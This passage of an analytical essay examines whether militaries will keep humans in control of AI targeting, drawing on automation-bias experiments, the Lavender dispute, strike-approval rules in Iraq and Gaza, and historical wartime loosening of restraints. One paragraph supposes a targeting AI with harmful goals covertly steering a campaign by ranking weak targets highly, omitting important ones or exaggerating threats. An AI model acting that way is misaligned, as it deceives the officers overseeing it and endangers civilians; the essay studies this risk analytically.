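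An Israeli experiment came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim that humans rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without having been tested.

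This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply follow a machine's recommendations. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, and people who trust the machine slightly less may still approve too many recommendations from both. The gap also disappeared when participants saw more detail about the intelligence. The experimenters regard this as an improvement because people weighed the recommendations more thoughtfully, but it also means the distrust was shallow enough for a better display to remove. If the software writes the explanation as well as the recommendation, the officer is still relying on a single source.

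Australian researchers found that AI advice, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainees in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds, in which a stranger carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

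In one set of clips, the trainees made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. The mistakes with the camera were shootings, since the right decision was to hold fire, and correct labels did not measurably reduce them. People who ignore the machine therefore don't necessarily judge well. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers had told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong.

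None of these experiments reproduces the conditions most likely to make approval a formality. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, so no participant had spent weeks watching it give correct advice. Nobody was reviewing a two-hundredth target at the end of a shift while a superior waited for the list. The West Point study could not test whether people miss what a machine leaves out, because it always gave participants a recommendation to respond to. Although the experiments are good evidence that military people can question AI advice, they provide little evidence about what those people do after a month with a system that rarely fails.

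### Officers' trust in AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Features such as the technology's accuracy, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed varied at random, and the officers rated how much they trusted it.

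Average trust was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the technology was fully autonomous and 0.68 when people shared control. It was lowest, at 0.47, when the most civilians died. One officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future but wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust barely changed depending on which other country had adopted the same technology, even if that country was China or Russia.

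These answers support the sceptic. The officers preferred human control even when they imagined a great-power war, and a rival's progress did not make them trust machines more. But their average response to full autonomy still fell slightly on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint of 0.5. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, the sample was also small, with nearly 100 usable responses, and Lushenko did not claim that it represented the whole military. The officers answered more than two years before the war with Iran, and many of their colleagues have since worked with much more capable software.

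Distrust restrains delegation only if officers act on it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them, which he called a serious problem. An officer who distrusts a system may still approve it because a superior wants it, because the rules allow it, or because the alternative looks worse. A survey that measured only trust would count that officer as a sceptic despite the approval.

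### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, software that helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. One described spending about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although an internal check had found the system wrong in about a tenth of cases. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine critical of US military policy, concludes from +972's reporting that the people in the loop only gave algorithmic decisions "a veneer of authorization".

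At twenty seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or seventeen twelve-hour shifts. If the error rate was 10 per cent across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The list was not a count of strikes, however, and no published records show how long officers spent on the people Israel did attack.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, similarly says that in Israeli forces generally, only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

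Outside experts disagree too. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that humans approved targets within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept. David Kovar, a specialist in cyber security and AI who has Pentagon contracts, said in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop to validate" targets.

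When software scores people by confidence level, an important decision comes before any strike is reviewed, because somebody has to choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that a low threshold could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign. Suppose a commander lowers the threshold and 5,000 names join the list. A human made that decision, and a human may approve every strike that follows, yet nobody judged those 5,000 people individually before the software put them forward. The choice of threshold is the last real decision if each later review takes twenty seconds, though with thorough reviews this is an efficient way to search.

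A second Israeli system, the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the Israeli military's stated goal is a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a human analyst's. That would be a strong safeguard if analysts reached their own conclusions first, but if they have already seen the software's recommendation, a match may show only that they agreed with it. RUSI doubts that the system is as sophisticated as media reports have suggested.

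Other militaries seem to regard Israel as unusually permissive. Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation than any US commander*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist, cites a European general who said Israel gave its targeting software more freedom to generate targets than the general would ever have received. When Israel and the United States planned the Iran campaign, Israeli officers arrived with a bank of thousands of targets, each already matched with a munition. American officers could reject any of them, but they started from a list that Israel's people and software had drawn up.

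### The pace of targeting in Iran

One intelligence official said that computer vision and then Claude raised the number of targets the Pentagon could process each day from fewer than 100 to 5,000. According to Steckler, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of the war with Iran, which is about 342 a day.

A simple calculation shows what such numbers could mean for human review. Imagine a headquarters with ten officers who each work a twelve-hour shift and do nothing but check targets. Together they have:

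10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes a day

The table divides that time by the number of targets. The last column instead assumes that one commander, also on a twelve-hour shift, must approve every target.

| Targets a day | What the number measures | Ten officers, one per target | One commander for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Processing before computer vision (upper limit) | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
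| 1,000 | Processing with computer vision | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | Processing with Claude added | 86 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 342 | Average strikes in Iran | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

Twenty-one minutes is enough to look at recent satellite images, read the file and ask a question. During the 96 hours when American forces struck 2,000 targets, the ten officers would still have had about fourteen minutes for each. So the rate of strikes in Iran doesn't by itself show that approval had become a formality. But if each target needed review by an analyst, a lawyer and a planner from among the ten, each reviewer would have had seven minutes per target instead of twenty-one.

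The ten officers are hypothetical, and the real number of reviewers is not public. Several headquarters may have shared the work. Staff could have checked many targets months before the war, which saves time but lets the information go out of date, as it reportedly had at the school in Minab. An average also combines targets as different as a well-known air base and a truck that will drive away in ten minutes.

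The 5,000 figure is harder to interpret because processing a target is not the same as approving it. If Maven did process that many a day during the campaign, American forces struck only about one in fifteen. Officers could then have spent twenty-one minutes on each target they struck and still have relied on the software to choose which targets to review. Such a review can catch a bad target near the top of the list but won't reveal a better one that the software ranked four-thousandth. No public account explains how officers narrowed the list.

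Whether faster software leaves less time for checking also depends on what a military does with the people it no longer needs. The headquarters would need 500 officers to give each of 5,000 targets the old seventy-two minutes, but the Army has advertised how few people it needs with the software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A force that kept some of those people as reviewers could work quickly and still check targets carefully, but needing fewer staff is a large part of the appeal.

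In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, defends the official position that humans still decide. He writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. But he also fears that these people will increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". This warning is more telling than the same one from a campaigner because Fecteau defends the system.

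Faster targeting can also change how much force a military uses, even if every approval is careful. The law of armed conflict doesn't require armies to attack every lawful target, and they have often left some alone because they lacked the staff to find them all. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, contrasts a human process that finds a hundred targets a year with software that generates fifty a day. Commanders with a long list of lawful targets may come to treat it as work to finish. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies as hostile as those in recent urban wars would have destroyed much less without the software.

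### Officers who set the machine aside

Some officers are instead wary of AI, like the warship captain who reportedly put off an AI-based update during the fighting with the Houthis. Postponing an unfamiliar update is easier than overruling software the whole crew already relies on, but the case suggests commanders don't always turn to AI when they are under attack.

Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues class the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew of the USS *Vincennes* acted on their own mistaken picture when the ship's computer had the correct one. But in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic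 Stability*, uses the Soviet case to show what a military could lose if it trusted such a system completely. Petrov was judging one extraordinary alarm, though, and an officer who sees hundreds of ordinary recommendations a day has much less reason to stop and question any of them.

Horowitz expects trust to change over a technology's life. Early on, people think it works better than it does and stop looking for errors. After some disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves, even as it improves. This would help explain the mixed evidence, since a crew with an unfamiliar update and a headquarters that has used Maven for years are at different stages. It also means that today's distrust does not reliably predict how officers will behave once the software has a long record of success.

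An AI system that only recommends targets has far less power than one that controls weapons. If it had harmful goals, it could not launch anything itself, and officers would notice if it recommended an American base. It would have to stick to plausible recommendations, and drone video or damage reports would expose some of the bad ones. Officers who became suspicious could ignore it, because they would control the launchers. Within those limits, it could still steer a campaign by ranking weak targets highly, leaving out important ones, or making an enemy look closer to attacking than it was.

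The sceptic's first premise is therefore stronger for weapons than for decisions. Much of Agent-5's authority in *AI 2027* comes from officials who almost always follow its advice. The experiments give some reason to doubt that trained officers would defer so completely, but the experiments tested simple judgments that people could check. Nobody has run a comparable test with an adviser that understands the war better than the officers do.

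Officers can always stop taking advice from software, but stopping becomes disruptive once a headquarters has reorganised around it. A general who lost faith in the software in the second week of a war could order the staff to work without it that afternoon. Twenty people would then have to do what once took 2,000, while superiors asked why the number of strikes had collapsed.

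## What past and present wars did to these restraints

The sceptical argument rests on the assumption that militaries' reasons for refusing to cede authority to AI will persist in war. Rules on the use of force loosen in wartime, but the power to decide may pass to a more junior officer rather than to a machine. AI comes closer to standing authority only if the machine receives that power. So for each war it matters who gained the power, which restraint gave way, how fast, and on whose order.

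### The submarine order of 1941

By 1941 the United States had agreed by treaty that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships, which had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless it resisted or refused to stop. Submarines could hardly comply, because they had few people to spare for boarding ships and no room for prisoners, and a single gun on a merchant ship was a serious danger to a submarine on the surface.

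Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. Congress did not declare war until the next day.

The speed is misleading, because Stark had been preparing for a year. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of naval officer Joel Holwitt's book of the same name, describes the steps. In December 1940 a war plan let fleet commanders close whole areas of sea to merchant ships and capture any that entered. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. By September Stark and his chief planner had decided to order unrestricted warfare as soon as fighting began, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call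 it retaliation. On 27 November Stark told Hart to expect the order.

According to Wisecup's (2010) review of the book, *Execute Against Japan*, Stark did not raise the matter with the State Department before the war because he knew it would never consent. The General Board, a panel of senior naval officers, had rejected a Naval War College proposal for the same policy, but Stark kept the paper and it influenced him. No known document shows that President Roosevelt or his navy secretary took part in the decision. HistoryNet's reviewer is reluctant to conclude that they didn't, since Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely and liked deniability. Either way, a few officers had abandoned this legal restraint in peacetime, and they acted once the war began.

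The order left submarine captains to decide how far to go. Lieutenant Commander Slade Cutter sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, was disgusted, and asked his admiral, Charles Lockwood, what to do about them. *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holwitt, 2009) recounts that Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter stopped sinking fishing boats, but other captains kept sinking them. In January 1943 Dudley Morton of USS *Wahoo* had his crew fire on the survivors of a troopship, reasoning that every soldier who reached the shore could go on to kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. The Navy never censured Morton, whose patrol had been its most successful so far.

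The war also reversed the career incentives. Before it, captains had learned to be cautious, and many thought that other navies could hunt them as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. The Navy still wanted that caution in November 1941, but within a few months it was removing some captains for lack of aggression.

The Navy did hand one decision to a machine. Its newest torpedo had an exploder that was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate under the keel. To save money and protect the secret, the Bureau of Ordnance, which had once rejected Sims's gunnery reports, never tested the device with a live warhead. In combat, captains saw almost at once that torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode at all, but the bureau blamed the captains' aim and took far longer to accept the failures. Submarines did not have reliable torpedoes until October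 1943, more than twenty-one months into the war.

The written rule never changed, and the instructions on maritime warfare that the Navy reissued in April 1944 still bound submarines to the 1930 treaty. But by the end of the war, American submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, and hunger was widespread in Japan.

In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the same rules by ordering crews to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones and not to rescue survivors. But the judges did not count these breaches towards his ten-year sentence. Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day at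 war. No American officer was tried over the policy, and Nimitz told the tribunal that the United States would probably do the same in future wars.

Directive 3000.09 could survive a major war in the same way, with its wording unchanged while officials ignore the senior review it requires. It is weaker than the 1930 treaty in one respect, because a deputy secretary can lawfully waive the review. But ignoring the review would be harder to keep quiet, since Congress now requires notice of waivers, and Stark had no duty to notify it.

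### Approving air strikes against Islamic State

American aircraft began bombing Islamic State in August 2014. For about the first year, only a four-star general at US Central Command could approve a strike that might kill a significant number of civilians. *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021), an article by the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces how that power then moved down the ranks. In September 2015 it passed to the three-star general commanding the campaign, who gave it to the one-star generals in charge of two "strike cells", the command posts in Baghdad and Erbil that ran the bombing. A year later a new commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, gave it to colonels in the strike cells. Enough officers then held the power for strikes to be approved at any hour.

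The power to approve strikes passed down gradually. According to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), the level of approval depended on how many civilians a strike endangered, and the riskiest strikes could still go to Central Command. Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman, said that after headquarters had repeatedly seen the same kind of target, such as oil trucks, it would tell the staff in Baghdad, "You don't need to show us that anymore." Generals stopped reviewing one familiar category of target, and then perhaps another, without anyone having to decide that they should stop supervising strikes.

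Software could gain authority the same way. If a system identified oil trucks correctly for six months, a headquarters might stop reviewing its targets. When the general's review ended in 2016, a colonel still looked at each strike, but without the headquarters' review, nobody might be checking the software's targets.

The next change came in December 2016, when the Iraqi advance into eastern Mosul had stalled and Iraq's best troops were taking heavy losses. On 26 December Townsend issued Tactical Directive 1, which let American advisers with the Iraqi units call in strikes themselves. Associated Press' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* describes one of them, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, taking a call in a village south of the city from an Iraqi general whose men were under mortar fire. Browning asked another base to find the mortar and destroy it. Before the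 directive, he said, the request would have gone through Baghdad.

In a little over two years, authority passed from a four-star general to a lieutenant colonel, five ranks lower. Advisers used it less than the order allowed. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021) reports that most strikes still went through the strike cells, which controlled the airspace and had more staff to keep aircraft and shells out of each other's way. A new permission changes little until its recipients have the means to use it, and software could supply much of what Browning's phones lacked.

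In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers brought down a building in western Mosul. American investigators later counted at least 105 dead civilians and concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. The Washington Times (2017) reported that commanders denied the new rules had led to civilian deaths. It also noted that the rules had changed the previous December, under President Obama. The timing doesn't show that the new rules caused this strike. But the Pentagon's law of war manual, which The Cipher Brief quotes, supports referring risky strikes to senior commanders because they probably understand the wider situation better and have more resources for extra precautions.

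The bombing of Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, was more intense than that of Mosul, with an average of 704 strikes a month compared with 189, according to Tarini and colleagues. This was partly because America's Syrian allies had few heavy weapons. A later RAND study attributed civilian deaths in Raqqa mainly to conditions in the city and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). The study found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies and did not accuse it of breaking the law. Commanders could therefore greatly loosen the approval requirements for strikes, and many civilians could die, without anyone breaking a rule.

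Lambeth thinks the rules should never have been so tight. In his view, a slow start and restrictions designed for a different kind of war prolonged the campaign by two years or more, during which Islamic State went on killing people. Even if he is right, the episode is a problem for the sceptic's argument. Islamic State could not have defeated the United States, so Washington could have kept the restraint, but it gave it up to win faster.

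### Limits on civilian deaths in Gaza

Israel loosened its rules much faster. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024 reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, about six and a half hours after Hamas began its attack, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the power to approve strikes that risked killing up to twenty civilians each. The order allowed such strikes on ordinary fighters as well as commanders. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had usually approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more.

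The newspaper found that another order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day, and that the military dropped this limit two days later. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected would each endanger more than 100 people. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

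The law of armed conflict sets no fixed limit on how many civilians an attack may kill. Killing twenty civilians might be proportionate in an attack on a headquarters but disproportionate in an attack on one junior fighter. Israel's limits came from its own orders, which its commanders could change quickly.

A fixed limit also makes approval depend heavily on the estimate of civilian harm. According to the same investigation, officers often relied on a simple model that used mobile phone activity in a neighbourhood to estimate how many people were still in a building. If forty people lived in an apartment block before the war and phone use in the neighbourhood has fallen to a quarter of its old level, the model's estimate is ten. That is half the limit, so the officer may approve the strike. But if relatives from elsewhere have moved in, there may be sixty people in the block. An officer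 who only compares the estimate with the limit has left the judgment to the people who chose the limit and built the model.

In Gaza, Israel used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to software, including the disputed Lavender system, to find more. More permissive limits also let junior officers approve more of the targets the software found. The officers' authority and the software's influence grew at the same time, and neither change required an order that let a machine decide.

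Israel later restored some of the restraint. Starting in November 2023, amid foreign criticism and a need to save ammunition, it halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The new limit was still well above the prewar norm.

### The Predator patrols

Procurement and service culture gave way more slowly than legal limits did. When Robert Gates became US defense secretary in December 2006, American troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for five years and in Iraq for more than three. They wanted far more video from Predator and Reaper drones than the Air Force was providing. In a speech in April 2008, Gates said that getting more surveillance to the war zones had been "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force that reported to him so that he could get around the services.

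The usual measure is the number of patrols, each of which keeps one drone over an area around the clock and needs several aircraft and crews working in shifts. The Air Force was flying about a dozen when Gates arrived. In April 2009 he announced a goal of fifty by fiscal 2011, which he described as 62 per cent more than the current level and 127 per cent more than a little over a year earlier. His percentages imply these numbers:

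50 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 31 patrols in April 2009

50 ÷ 2.27 ≈ 22 patrols in early 2008

There were roughly fifty when Gates left office in mid-2011. The number had therefore grown about fourfold in four and a half years.

In June 2008 Gates forced out the Air Force's top civilian, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley, citing the mishandling of nuclear weapons. A bomber crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and the military had sent parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan by mistake. Many people in the Air Force suspected that their quarrels with Gates over drones and the F-22 fighter also counted against them. The new chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, supported the drone expansion. He had flown transport and special operations aircraft, whereas his predecessors had come from fighters or bombers.

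War alone did not end the resistance, since the Air Force had been at war for years before Gates applied pressure. Gates was willing to dismiss its leaders, and he got most of what he wanted in under five years. The Air Force bought the drones the war required, but it kept a pilot for each and put off the technology he had requested to let one pilot fly several.

Some of the old preferences returned as the wars wound down. In 2020 Byrnes complained that the Air Force was still trying to cut its remotely piloted aircraft from the budget. When it reported a shortage of 1,200 fighter pilots, it did not mention that it had gained almost as many pilots for its armed drones.

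### Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best current evidence, because it is fighting a much larger neighbour for its survival and both sides have access to modern AI. Its senior leaders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, and later resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that the leaders thought both were too crude. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from soldiers at the front eventually overrode the doubts. Cultural resistance to a cheap, effective weapon can evidently outlast the start of a war for national survival, but in Ukraine it didn't last long once the delay meant losing territory.

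Equipment testing changed even more. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It has since done so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that troops didn't worry about a drone that might fail: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude makes much more sense for a cheap drone with a pilot than for a system that would choose targets for a whole front.

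President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate drone service, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024. In June 2025 he put Robert Brovdi in command, a former grain trader who had volunteered in 2022 and built up one of the best-known drone units. Under Rosen's theory of military innovation, the new specialists would have needed decades to reach senior rank, but Brovdi went from volunteer to head of a service in a little over three years. A government at war can evidently create a career path much faster than the Pentagon's promotion system could.

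Ukraine continued to rely on human pilots even as its drones became more autonomous. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. The object-recognition software that fits on a small drone performs about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory version, and one analyst attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

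Jamming gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous, since a drone that has lost its radio link must either act alone or fail. Both armies found another solution in fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam and which keeps the pilot in control until the drone strikes. The cable limits where a drone can go, so it will not suit every mission. Still, two armies under extreme pressure put great effort into a technology that keeps a person in charge.

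They are also handing over the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target and the drone continues towards it if the link fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 each. A study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. For a drone that costs $500, taking the middle of each range, the cost of getting one to its target is:

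without the module: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300

with the module: $800 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,070

The pilot also needs about one attempt instead of seven. A commander short of pilots and money would accept that. The drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions because the pilot still chooses what to attack.

Ukraine has gone further in some cases. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that, according to its maker, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone had attacked targets without human control on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia to attack parked bombers. The service said pilots flew the drones and AI took over on some when the signal failed. Parked bombers are easy targets to entrust to AI because they don't move, look like nothing else nearby and have few civilians around them.

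According to Steckler, every unmanned system in use as of August 2026 still needed at least one human pilot. Drones that coordinate in swarms remained immature, and in January The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated". Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in 2025 that AI was used almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

Ukraine appears to have no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so human control seems to depend mostly on how well the systems perform and on commanders' judgment. Ukraine is bound by Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons. When it joined the International Criminal Court, effective January 2025, it used a clause that lets a new member reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. That weakens the threat of prosecution for Ukrainian officers, though lawyers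 dispute how far the clause applies because Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction in earlier declarations.

### Patriot's mistakes in 2003

In one well-documented case, a war led a military to take authority away from a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries could automatically detect a missile, classify it and launch an interceptor, or they could leave the launch to the crew. The crews had learned to trust the software because they had very little time to think when a ballistic missile was approaching.

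On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal had not worked, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not check with others with a better view of the sky. They had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such a missile were too broad, and that the aircraft would probably have been reclassified if the operators had waited.

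Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. By Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), a false track looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The launchers had been on standby, but the system was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had meant to order a launch. Human control had depended on the standby setting, and people changed it without considering the automatic-fire setting.

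A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later compared about 41,000 coalition sorties with nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots had engaged. With so many friendly aircraft about, even a very accurate system will make fatal mistakes. If Patriot misread one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, the expected number of errors would be:

41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2

The panel thought the system was too automatic for such conditions and recommended more human oversight. The Army changed the software, training and firing procedures, and crews relied less on the automatic mode. This supports the sceptic's view that officers will take back authority they gave to a machine if it performs badly, even during a war.

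The slower Patriot put few people in danger, however, because Iraq fired few missiles and its air force did not fly. A battery facing forty missiles, with hardly any friendly aircraft nearby, would have a good reason to switch back to automatic fire. Human control also depends on skill. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, argued in 2017 that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that the Army had not kept up the training this required.

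Who the victims were may also have mattered. Patriot killed three American and allied airmen, whose services wanted to know why. None of the American strikes on civilians in Afghanistan and Iran described earlier has led to a comparable limit on the systems involved. An AI system whose errors mainly harmed foreign civilians might keep its authority longer than one that killed friendly airmen.

### Who gained authority, and how quickly

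| War | Restraint that changed | Speed | On whose order | Who gained authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific, 1941 | Treaty limits on submarines | Hours, after a year of planning | Head of the Navy | Submarine captains |
| Islamic State, 2014–2017 | Senior approval of strikes | Just over two years | Campaign commanders and Central Command | Colonels, then advisers at the front |
| Gaza, 2023 | Limits on civilian deaths | Hours | Military leadership | Mid-ranking officers, with more reliance on software |
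| Iraq and Afghanistan, 2006–2011 | Air Force reluctance to buy drones | Four and a half years | Defense secretary | Nobody new; more drone pilots |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Testing rules and leaders' doubts | Months to years | Government, pressed by soldiers | Pilots and small units; drones for the last part of an attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | Automatic firing became more restricted | Weeks to years | US Army | Human crews, at the machine's expense |

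The restraints that were simply orders disappeared fastest. Israel's leaders only had to change a number, and Stark only had to send a message. Restraints built into factories, training courses and people's loyalties took years to change, even when lives depended on it. This is awkward for the sceptic, because the rule that a person must approve each attack is an order. Building a machine that could take over the job takes longer, but a military can do much of that work before a war starts, as Stark did with his planning.

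Defeat was a real prospect only in Ukraine, and possibly in the Pacific in 1941. The United States was far stronger than Islamic State, and Israel far stronger than Hamas, yet both loosened their rules. A military can give up a restraint without fearing for its country's survival. Casualties, public anger or a stalled offensive may be enough.

These wars are not a fair sample of wartime restraints, because most of them are known for the ones that failed. Poison gas is the usual example of a restraint that held. Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other in battle, even when they were losing, though Japan used gas in China. Each expected the other side to retaliate with gas, and gas offered no decisive advantage against troops with masks. Restraints on autonomy lack both protections. An enemy can't easily tell whether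 a person or a program chose a target, so it has nothing definite to retaliate against, and a faster weapon may well be decisive.

### Whether people kept control only for want of capable machines

In most of these wars, commanders under pressure gave authority to people further down the chain of command. In 1941 no machine could have commanded a submarine, and in 2016 none could have done Browning's job, which involved judging how reliable an Iraqi general's phone call was and working out where the mortar might be. Even a commander who preferred machines would have had to choose a person, so the sceptic can't use these cases to show that militaries prefer people.

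Cases where a machine could do the job are more informative. The US Navy used torpedoes that homed in on sound during the Second World War. In 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 mines in the waters around Japan, some with counters that let a set number of ships pass before the mine exploded. Patriot crews already trusted the system's automatic mode when the 2003 Iraq war began. Ukrainian drones finish attacks on their own when their pilots lose contact. In each case, as with Phalanx, the military accepted the machine with little argument because it was good enough and the alternative was worse.

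Mines are the closest of these to standing authority. A minefield attacks whatever sets it off, with no further human decision, for months or years until someone clears it or the mines stop working. Most countries banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Convention of 1997, largely because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier. In June 2025 Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the treaty, although under its terms a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were not at war, also left, citing the threat from Russia.

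A government that accepts mines has not agreed to an AI commander, because a mine can't move, change its own rules or choose which town to leave undefended. The same is true of every other machine in these wars, since each had a narrow task and limits that people set in advance. No government gave a machine anything like authority over a whole coast, but no government had a machine capable of exercising it.

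Ukraine comes closest to showing a preference for people, since its commanders keep training pilots even though they have some capable software. But Steckler's account suggests that they do so because pilots hit more targets. If that is the main reason, the preference will last only as long as the pilots' advantage. The sceptic would have better evidence if an army kept its pilots after software had outperformed them, in a war it might lose, but this has not happened yet.

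## Whether the restraints would hold in a war between great powers

No great powers have fought each other since armed forces began using modern AI, so there is no direct precedent to consult. People who expect the restraints to fail in such a war rely on four premises:

1. Jamming will cut the links between machines and their human operators.
2. Combat will move too fast for people to decide.
3. Armies will lose trained people faster than they can replace them.
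4. Each side will expect the other to delegate first.

If all four hold, an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. This is a good argument for temporary permissions with fixed limits, but a much weaker one for standing authority, which some of the same facts count against.

### Jamming

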